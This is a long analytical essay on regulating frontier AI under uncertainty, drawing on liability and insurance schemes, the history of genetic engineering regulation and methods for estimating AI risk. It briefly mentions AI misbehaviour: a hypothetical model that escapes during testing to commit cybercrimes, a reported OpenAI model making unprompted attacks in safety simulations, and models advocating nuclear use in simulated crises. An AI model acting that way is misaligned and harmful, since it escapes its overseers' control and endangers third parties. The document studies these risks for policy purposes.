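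The argument favours application-specific rules only if people learn about AI one use at a time and early mistakes are small enough to learn from. Both conditions seem plausible for diagnosis, where a hospital can compare a tool's answers with what later happens to patients, but neither is obvious for a model that might help somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack.

But AEI has also published *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), which defends the general legal principles that govern harmful conduct everywhere and warns that special penalties for using AI would deter people from adopting it. People can evidently share Howell's distrust of early regulation but disagree with her about the form that rules should take.

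She also thinks there is less need to hurry than people think, because developers have good commercial reasons to avoid harming anyone. In the interview she cites a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny fraction of all uses. CSIS reports that Stanford's count for 2025 was 362. Since people also used AI far more by then, the rate may not have risen. But a low rate of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about rare disasters.

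### How liability and insurance create incentives

Howell's recommendation to accept some harm is much easier to defend if the victims are compensated. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes her October report as proposing "an insurance fund or funds", possibly international, along with more independent evaluation of models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives a reason to make such a fund international, which is that companies deploy AI across borders but liability law usually applies only within a country.

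Liability is attractive under uncertainty because the government doesn't have to estimate anything in advance. Suppose a company could spend $2 million a year on a check that would lower the annual chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. If the company would have to pay for the accident, the check saves it an average of 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year, so it has a good reason to spend the $2 million. No official needs to know the probability or even that the check exists. But the company needs some idea of the probability, and under Knightian uncertainty it may have none it can defend.

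Courts can hold a company liable only if it was careless, which means deciding what care was reasonable, or they can impose strict liability, under which the company pays even if it did nothing wrong. Strict liability seems well suited to AI, because victims may be unable to show what went wrong inside a model. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend it for some AI harms, together with compulsory insurance for some applications. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, thinks the usual argument for strict liability is biased, and treats the availability of insurance as a limit on how far strict liability can sensibly extend.

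*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. A government could offer developers immunity from lawsuits in return for safeguards such as outside audits. Or it could set up a no-fault fund, which pays victims quickly because nobody has to prove who was to blame. But such a fund may do nothing to make AI safer if every developer contributes the same amount, because a careless developer then pays no more than a careful one.

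Private insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect customers' precautions, refuse cover to companies that don't meet a safety standard, and pay for research. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of workplace accidents in the United States. After the law made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems and so has an interest in a larger market for it. He says he did his research before joining the company and without its money.

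Insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance therefore makes an industry safer only when the insurer's inspections and prices reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

### What an insurer needs to know

Howell suggests that insurance is a more constructive response to uncertainty than risk management, which presumes knowledge that nobody has. But insurers ordinarily need the same knowledge to set a premium, because they have to estimate how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost.

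Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will very rarely see more than twenty. It can charge each company $100,000 plus expenses and profit, and keep $200 million available for a bad year. If it knows only that the probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, it can't do this, because the right premium before expenses and profit could be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million.

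Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average yearly loss is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion when the model fails, so it needs fifty times as much money available. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

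A cap on losses can partly make up for a missing probability. An insurer that promises to pay no more than $50 million in total can guess at the premium and stay solvent if the guess is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which limit each investor's loss to the original stake. Investors hand over money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. Because they have already paid, the money is certain to be there when victims need it. However, somebody else has to bear any harm above the cap.

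A public fund of the kind Howell suggests could work without a good estimate of the risk, because a government can raise more money after a disaster. But developers may learn little from its charges about how dangerous their own models are. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a possible compromise, in which frontier developers jointly pay for damage that exceeds the assets of the developer that caused it. Each firm's share would be set by a formula based on inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. This requires knowing only which firms are riskier than others, which is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. But computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger here too, and a firm that invests in better safeguards wouldn't pay less unless the formula took them into account.

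### Insurers withdraw from AI

Insurers have so far responded to uncertainty about AI mostly by trying not to cover it. By April 2026, according to press reports cited by CSIS, US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers applied for such exclusions in 2026, and a standard exclusion for generative AI that many insurers can adopt took effect that January. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff claimed that AI was involved.

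The reasons match the difficulties in the example. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for insurability and found that it failed three outright. For example, the largest possible loss was too great, and customers knew far more about their own use of AI than insurers could find out. Past claims are little help with pricing, since the losses CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars for an error by Air Canada's chatbot to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case.

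An approved exclusion allows an insurer to stop covering AI but does not require it to, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use the one it obtained. Most older policies probably still cover AI, and companies can generally still insure against physical injury and property damage that it causes. Some specialist insurers are also starting to cover AI. Munich Re, for instance, insures an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating it. This is good evidence for Howell's preference for focusing on particular uses, because an insurer can measure how often one tool makes one kind of mistake. Once the insurer has measured this, however, the mistakes are an ordinary risk with a known probability. The specialists' policies also cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

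The history of insurance against hacking suggests that a bigger market for AI insurance may develop, but slowly. Insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies, and took about twenty years to build a substantial separate business. Even then, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers had competed on price and seldom enforced good security. According to EconoFact, a publication by economists, past losses will probably be a similarly weak guide for AI because the technology changes so quickly. Trout is more hopeful. He points out that insurers now scan their customers' computer systems continuously for weaknesses, and that testing an AI model costs an insurer far less than testing a nuclear reactor.

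If insurers do withdraw, AI may become more restricted than Howell would like. CSIS observes that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as though it were illegal. Businesses that carry on will bear much of the cost of failures themselves. Except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A clinic that pays $24,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a faulty model would recover at most $24,000 under the contract. The clinic would then have the strongest reason to prevent the fault, but it is poorly placed to fix the model.

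### When the firm is smaller than the harm

Liability also gives too little incentive for precaution to a firm that can cause more harm than it can pay for. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a model that could cause $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million safeguard would remove the danger.

If the chance of disaster is 1%, the safeguard prevents an average loss of 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion, so society gains from it. But the developer can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own average loss is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

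The same problem arises whenever the chance of disaster is between 0.3% and 3%, not just at 1%. The safeguard is worthwhile for society if the chance is above 0.3% ($300 million divided by $100 billion), but the developer profits from buying it only if the chance is above 3%. Holding the developer liable for all the damage doesn't change this, because the developer couldn't pay the full amount.

Insurance for the whole $100 billion would solve the problem if the insurer charged $1 billion without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, but no such policy is available. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, for which a fair premium in this example would be $3 million. A developer also has little reason to buy more cover than the law requires, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

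Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof firms, which can't pay all the damages they might owe, take too little care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. He adds that a firm close to bankruptcy may instead spend freely on safety, using money its creditors would otherwise get. This matters less for unlikely disasters. A high market value also doesn't guarantee that an AI developer could pay, because the disaster that led to the claims might destroy investors' confidence in the company.

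### When insurance disciplines a developer

Trout's framework starts by asking whether a firm already has enough reason to be careful. If it does, insurance can only add moral hazard. If it doesn't, an insurer may improve matters, provided that it has the means and the motive to control its customer's conduct. He sorts accidents by who suffers and how large the loss is, with AI examples like these:

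| | Customers suffer | Other people suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | An AI coding tool shuts down a customer's main systems | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Developers have a commercial reason to protect their customers, who can take their business elsewhere if they are harmed. Other people don't have this leverage. Firms also tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with large, rare accidents that harm people who are not customers.

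He thinks competition makes the problem worse for frontier AI. A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit, and one developer's disaster could ruin the reputation of all of them. An insurer that covers the whole industry gains from any research that makes the industry safer, just as a company that insures every house in a street gains more from fireproofing one house than its owner does.

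Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. Insurers sometimes find it more profitable to spend money on lawyers than on safety, and some that cover hacking have provided lawyers who withheld investigators' findings from the customer to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Large developers may instead insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and have little independence from it. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Even if the insurer couldn't tell safe models from dangerous ones, it could charge more as a developer expanded, which would discourage reckless growth. It would still have to set the overall level of premiums, partly by having underwriters estimate imagined scenarios.

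This plan is more promising than leaving developers to buy ordinary policies, but it fits poorly with the rest of Howell's argument. Requiring insurance before a disaster is a form of advance regulation. The requirement also applies to the developer however customers use the model, because the accidents that Trout thinks insurance can best discourage aren't specific to any one application.

Nuclear power, his main precedent, combined private insurance with government inspection and public money. Congress created a federal backstop in 1957 because insurers wouldn't cover reactors at a price power companies could afford. CSIS proposes preparing a backstop for AI too, but notes that about a hundred American reactors are in known places under a single regulator, while one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies. A backstop would help victims, but it would also leave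 taxpayers with the largest losses, so developers would again have less reason to prevent them.

### Losses that money cannot repair

All these schemes assume that enough people and institutions survive a disaster to pay for it. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than any private insurer could pay. After a disaster on that scale, a public fund would mostly move losses from some survivors to others. Payments can support the families of the dead but can't compensate the dead. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to claim damages, so the prospect of paying them can't deter a developer from causing it.

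Irreversible harm also undermines Howell's argument for learning from experience. According to HealthExec, she compares the present with the early days of the motor vehicle, and says that refusing a journey because it might be dangerous guarantees that there will be no progress. Cars injured people one crash at a time, so lawmakers could study the crashes and improve the rules. With an irreversible catastrophe, they would learn only after the damage was permanent.

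Howell partly accepts this. She writes in AEI's July 2024 post that when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown, regulators should compare the worst outcomes of releasing a technology and of withholding it, and should prevent its release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. She doesn't say how they would know when that is. But withholding a model is a model-level rule made in advance, so in the most serious cases her reasoning supports regulating the model rather than each application.

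## What the regulation of genetic engineering shows

Governments have regulated genetic engineering for fifty years, long enough to check some of these arguments against experience. US officials began with detailed rules for laboratories when nobody knew how dangerous the work was. The United States and Europe later regulated engineered crops differently, and both had to reconsider when breeders adopted a new technique.

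### What scientists did not know in 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into a bacterium that would copy it. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer, or that bacteria with added resistance genes might cause infections that antibiotics couldn't cure. They could name these outcomes but had no record of accidents from which to estimate the probabilities, so they faced Knightian uncertainty.

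In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to suspend the most worrying experiments until an international conference could discuss them. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), written by the organisers, recommended building containment into the design of every experiment and matching it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It acknowledged that the estimates would at first be largely intuitive, but the participants could still rank experiments without probabilities. For example, moving DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature seemed safer than putting a tumour virus's DNA into a gut bacterium.

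"Match the containment to the risk" is a principle. It doesn't tell a biologist which room to work in or what to wear.

### Detailed rules under uncertainty

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines sixteen months later, in June 1976. Talbot, an NIH official, explained in a 1983 history that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, a standard laboratory, to P4, which the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare described as specially designed for work with potentially epidemic pathogens. Researchers in P4 laboratories might wear full-body suits.

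Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For one class of experiment, the NIH required that no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria be able to preserve the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside. If a researcher spilled 10 billion of them, about 100 at most would pose any danger. Nobody could estimate the chance that those 100 would start an epidemic, but a microbiologist could test whether bacteria survived, so the NIH could set a numerical limit on that one step towards an epidemic.

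The guidelines are a partial counterexample to the argument that detailed rules should wait until lawmakers know more. The NIH knew little about the danger but a good deal about the precautions, because laboratories had handled deadly germs for decades and a sealed room holds back a bacterium whatever genes it carries. The assignment of experiments to containment levels was weaker because it depended on guesses about which DNA was dangerous, and the NIH soon had to change it.

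Containment was impossible for deliberate releases into the environment, and the guidelines simply said that nobody should begin them "at the present time". They also left a large gap, because they bound only researchers who received NIH money. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to explore every way of making other laboratories follow them.

### How the NIH relaxed its guidelines

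Researchers then tested some of the fears. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, and infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. In this form, the viral DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself, and often not infectious at all.

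The first major revision took effect in January 1979, thirty months after the original guidelines. A further revision in January 1980 lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Between 1978 and July 1982, the NIH published three complete new versions. It could move this quickly because its advisory committee discussed each proposed change and any public comments in an open meeting, and the NIH director then decided. Just before the 1979 revision took effect, the committee gained 14 new members, six of whom weren't biologists, so scientists were no longer judging their own work alone. Although the NIH relaxed the guidelines, it kept them mandatory in its April 1982 version, as the committee had advised when it considered an alternative set of rules in the early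 1980s.

This history weakens the objection that detailed rules must go out of date. In Kaplow's terms, a rule that an agency can easily rewrite doesn't have to be applied thousands of times to justify the work of writing it. But conditions were favourable, because the NIH could withdraw a researcher's grant and its main questions concerned a bacterium that scientists could study in a laboratory. Officials also learned much more from the results about K-12 than about other organisms.

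Some of the early precautions were probably excessive, but the evidence for this was not available in 1976. Some of it came from experiments that the strict rules had allowed to continue under containment. Asilomar is therefore a better example of cautious learning than of a ban or of waiting for harm.

### Two ways to regulate a crop

The ban on releases only postponed the question of how to regulate engineered crops, which are useful only outdoors. The United States answered it in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the framework divided the work among the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The agencies were to rely on existing statutes and judge a product by what it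 did instead of how it was made.

The USDA found this difficult. Its main statute for the purpose covered plant pests, which are organisms that injure or infect plants, and an ordinary maize plant isn't one. Its 1987 rules therefore treated an engineered plant as a pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. This covered most engineered plants at the time, because developers usually used material from a plant pest to carry new genes into the plant.

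So the American system also depended on a technique, but indirectly, through the kind of proxy that failed in the computer export controls. A harmless plant needed a permit if a pest was used to make it. A plant made without one could escape the rules even if it was likely to become a weed, a problem the USDA acknowledged in 2017. By using old statutes, officials avoided waiting for Congress, but they had to regulate crops for a reason that had little to do with most of the dangers.

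The USDA relaxed its rules as it gained experience. From 1993 it let developers introduce certain crops by notifying the agency instead of getting a permit, and let them petition to have a plant released from the rules altogether.

The European Community based its rules on the technique itself. Its 1990 directive, and the 2001 directive that replaced it, required anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism (GMO) to get official consent after an assessment of that organism. People who, like Stephen Gardiner, see modified crops as a possible case for maximin can most easily justify this requirement. It applies to a specific technology but is worded fairly generally, since assessors have to work out which harms matter for each plant.

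The 2001 directive exempted some older techniques. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and have kept the useful plants. A farmer could grow these plants without going through the GMO procedure.

### The same plant under different rules

Gene editing disturbed both systems. The best-known tool, CRISPR, which scientists described in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) repeats a comparison that likens CRISPR to a scalpel and earlier genetic engineering to a blacksmith's hammer. A breeder can use CRISPR to make a small change that might also have arisen by chance, without adding genes from another species.

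In July 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled on such plants in case C-528/16, brought by a French farmers' union and other groups. It held that the 2001 directive's exemption didn't cover mutation techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, after the directive was adopted. Edited plants therefore needed the same consent as other GMOs.

The ruling is more reasonable than its critics sometimes suggest. The directive exempted older methods because of their long safety record, and a new method has no such record. But the ruling makes the age of the technique decisive, even where two techniques produce exactly the same plant. Suppose that a wheat plant has lost five letters of DNA from one gene, and that the change doesn't make it tolerate a herbicide or produce an insecticide. Its legal treatment depends on how, where and when somebody made it:

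| How the breeder made the change | Rules that apply | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | EU, 2001 directive | Exempt from GMO consent |
| Gene editing | EU, until July 2028 | Needs consent as a GMO |
| Gene editing | EU, from July 2028 | Treated like a conventional plant once officials have verified the change |
| Gene editing | US, 2020 rule | Exempt if conventional breeding could produce the plant |
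| Gene editing | US, since December 2024 | Depends largely on whether the breeder used a plant pest |

The first two rows also create an enforcement problem. A network of European laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish an edited plant from a natural or conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence. An inspector therefore can't tell from the wheat in a shipment whether it is legal. A rule that regulates a technique works best when the technique leaves a trace, as inserting foreign genes generally does.

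### Europe's new law

A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the old law was unfit for some edited plants. Parliament approved a replacement on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The new law came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). European breeders still work under the 2018 ruling.

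The text of the new law, the European Union's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), divides edited plants into two categories. Those in category 1 are ones that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they leave the GMO system. For plants with targeted mutations, the law sets these limits:

- A breeder may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters at a time, or delete any number.
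- Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes.
- The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have three times as many as a plant with two.

All other edited plants belong to category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

These limits are detailed, but they measure how closely a plant resembles the products of conventional breeding, and changing twenty-one letters isn't suddenly more dangerous than changing twenty. Under the law, checking whether a plant belongs in category 1 involves no risk assessment. A deletion could still change a plant in a harmful way, and officials would then have to rely on the ordinary laws on food, seeds and the environment.

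The EU's new plant law regulates plants partly by their traits and partly by how they were bred, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as regulating the final plant instead of the process. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1. One reason given in the law is that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds, whatever the breeding method. But a breeder who obtains the same tolerance by conventional means doesn't face the GMO procedure.

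The drafters have at least planned for the limits to become outdated. The Commission can adjust them without a new law as scientists learn more about the changes that occur in nature. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that Europe still has no comparable procedure for edited farm animals or microorganisms. The legislators left these out because they thought less was known about them.

### America's failed reform

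The USDA had been trying to replace its plant-pest test since 2004. The department proposed a new rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and dropped the proposal in 2015. It published another in January 2017 and withdrew it that November. The rule it adopted in May 2020 exempted plants that conventional breeding could produce, and plants whose new trait worked in a way the department had already found safe for other plants. ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) counts at least 99 engineered plants that the department exempted under the new rule.

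On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. The court found that the USDA had failed to explain why it abandoned its earlier plan to screen engineered plants for the risk of becoming weeds, and that the agency had ignored contrary evidence about conventional breeding. It did not find that the exempted plants were dangerous.

That evidence was a 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences. The USDA had reasoned that conventional breeding was acceptably safe, so an edited plant that breeders could have produced conventionally must be acceptable too. This is a clever way to decide without probabilities, because a regulator can show that two plants are equally dangerous without knowing how dangerous either is. But the argument also requires the conventional plant to be safe enough, and according to the 2002 study, nobody should assume this. Europe's new law uses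 the same comparison. Few people want officials to assess every new tomato variety, so the choice of baseline partly reflects how much familiar risk a society will tolerate.

The study also concluded that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding, yet called it a "useful and justifiable regulatory trigger". These views are compatible because officials may sensibly use a technique to decide which plants to look at first, even if the technique isn't what makes a plant dangerous.

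The court accepted the exemption for familiar traits because the USDA had acknowledged the 2002 study and explained why thirty years of its own assessments had led it to a different conclusion. This suggests the other exemption might have survived if the department had justified it properly. An agency that wants to revise detailed rules as evidence arrives has to address the evidence against the revision openly, or a court may reinstate earlier rules that nobody involved thinks ideal.

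The USDA went back to its older rules. In May 2026 it asked the public whether it should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all (National Law Review, *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*, 2026). It still decides petitions one at a time. In August 2026 it deregulated a chestnut tree engineered to tolerate a fungal blight (Mondaq, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered For Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). The college that developed the tree had first petitioned more than six years earlier, though it later had to revise its petition.

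Both crop systems were much harder to change than the NIH guidelines. Twenty-two years after the USDA first announced a review, it is asking some of the same questions again. Europe's new law will apply ten years after the 2018 ruling. The trouble in both cases came mainly from defining which plants the rules covered by the methods breeders used at the time. Looser wording about safety wouldn't have helped a breeder whose plant was covered because of how it was made.

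### Comparing the results

American farmers adopted engineered crops quickly, and these now make up more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton. European farmers have grown very little apart from one insect-resistant maize, which the EU approved in 1998. The European directive didn't forbid engineered crops, so the two legal systems alone don't explain the difference. European governments stopped approving new ones between 1998 and 2004 because many voters and some ministers opposed them. They have since approved dozens for import, mostly as animal feed, after much the same kind of scientific assessment as crops for cultivation undergo.

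The cost figures don't separate the two systems either. In a 2011 survey paid for by the industry group CropLife International, companies reported spending an average of $136 million and about 13 years to bring a new engineered trait to market. They attributed about $35 million of this to regulatory testing and registration. These companies wanted to sell in many countries, so they had to satisfy several regulators. An American farmer who exports maize to Europe also has a reason to avoid varieties that Europe hasn't approved, so each system affects what people grow under the other.

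The major scientific reviews have been fairly reassuring about the crops themselves. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though weeds had evolved resistance to herbicides and become a serious problem for farmers. A 2010 summary of more than 130 EU-funded research projects concluded that genetic modification wasn't in itself riskier than conventional breeding. These findings cover the plants that developers chose to sell and regulators allowed, so they are weaker evidence about what people might have released without controls.

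The catastrophe that some people feared has not happened under either system, but this is poor evidence about which rules gave better protection. If the looser system had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of thirty years without one would still have been 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, it would have been about 97%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore be likely even if the looser rules were exposing the world to a danger that no regulator should accept.

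## Whether the risks of frontier AI can be given probabilities

Most of the arguments so far treat frontier AI as a case of Knightian uncertainty. Some forecasters and risk analysts disagree because they think usable probabilities exist, in which case regulators could weigh costs against benefits in the ordinary way. Other critics think nobody can even list all the dangers, which would make frontier AI a case of ignorance. Each group is right about some of the risks, which range from forged invoices to human extinction.

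### Harms that people can count

Fraud and computer intrusions happen often enough for officials and insurers to keep statistics on them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that analysts can trace the steps of an intrusion. An insurer can therefore estimate how many of its customers will suffer an intrusion next year, as it can for fires.

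It is hard to find out how much harm AI has caused. A company that pays a forged invoice may never learn whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little data on harms directly attributable to AI. A regulator may therefore know that fraud is increasing without knowing whether a rule for AI developers would reduce it.

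The absence of an event is also evidence. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how likely they can have been. Thirty years without an attack would be strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, because at that rate such a gap would be only about 4% likely. But as with engineered crops, a record of that length can't rule out a yearly chance of 1%. The limit also applies to years before attackers had today's AI models to help them.

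### Building an estimate from its parts

When an event has few precedents, analysts can divide it into steps and estimate each one. Engineers assess nuclear power stations this way, and Murray and colleagues have adapted the method to frontier AI. They choose a scenario, break it into measurable quantities and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators such as test scores, ask experts how a model with given scores would change each quantity, and combine the answers. For cyberattacks, the calculation is roughly:

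expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year. An attempt must pass three stages, with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, so it succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The 1,000 attempts produce 40 successes, each causing $2 million in damage, for a total of $80 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of passing the second stage to 80% and lets each group make ten attempts a year, the total rises to $320 million.

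By working through the steps, a regulator learns which abilities to test for, since help with a stage that attackers already find easy makes little difference. The analysis also produces predictions that can be proved wrong. If it implies a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay level, the analysts know they have made a mistake. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking, using estimates from human experts and language models that simulate experts.

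The result depends heavily on those estimates. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws many combinations from the ranges to show how the total might vary. If all six quantities in the example (attackers, attempts, three stages and damage) were half their estimates, the $80 million would fall to $1.25 million, and if all were double, it would rise to $5.12 billion. Such extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent, but experts who have read the same papers may well make the same mistake. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the limits of expert judgement about frontier AI have not been studied enough.

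The method is most convincing for hacking, where defenders have records of many of the steps. Murray and colleagues hope to extend it to loss of control over AI systems, but experts would have to guess at most of the steps there. The researchers don't claim that it works for more diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market.

Some people would like AI regulators to set numerical limits like those in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI developers are a long way from meeting such a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 9% for its risk modelling, partly because the company chose which dangers to track before modelling them and didn't state explicit probabilities.

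*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that building a risk model exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence even before anyone supplies a number. A regulator who can't justify a probability for the whole scenario may still find a step she can measure, as the National Institutes of Health did with the survival of weakened bacteria.

### What a test frequency measures

Tests of AI models also produce numbers that look like probabilities, such as the share of runs in which an OpenAI model made unprompted attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. This share is a real frequency, because testers can repeat the simulations as often as they like, but it comes from tests that lacked some of OpenAI's usual safeguards.

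To turn such a figure into a real-world probability, a regulator also needs to know how often similar situations arise and how often safeguards fail. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test runs, people use it 500 million times a year, and safeguards stop 99% of attacks. If one use in a million resembles the test, we should expect 500 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1 successful attack a year. If one use in a billion does, we should expect one every thousand years. More test runs would make the 20% more precise, but they wouldn't show how often real use resembles the test.

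Lohn mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. We can't infer the probability that a real crisis would turn nuclear from this figure, because the simulations had two opposing sides, as in the years around 1960, while today's world has several nuclear powers. Nobody knows, either, how far leaders would follow an AI model's advice.

Test frequencies are more useful for comparing models. If a new model misbehaves five times as often as its predecessor in the same test, a regulator has a reason to demand stronger safeguards even if she can't say how dangerous either model is. A test can also show that a feared behaviour is possible.

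### Three ways to defend an estimate of extinction

Human extinction is the hardest risk to give a probability, because there are no past examples to count and no agreed account of how it would happen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic, and reject all three as a basis for policy.

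The forecaster could reason inductively from similar past events. Car insurers do this well, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they use. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. As with Knight's factory extension, the forecaster has no sound way to choose which cases to use for comparison.

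A deductive estimate starts from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike even though nobody has recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and worked out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. They also know roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not establish whether people could control the system.

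The remaining option is to trust a forecaster's judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, the median was 0.38%.

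Narayanan and Kapoor have an ingenious argument that comparing forecasters' track records can't settle the matter. They compare a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with a cautious one, who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. Under a standard scoring rule, the perfect forecaster's average lead is roughly 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per event. Luck has a much larger effect. After *N* forecasts, the typical error in the average score is about √(0.1/*N*), which doesn't fall to 0.0001 until *N* reaches 10 million. Telling the two apart reliably would take something like a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore say 1% whenever the true probability was one in a million, without anyone being able to tell from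 her record.

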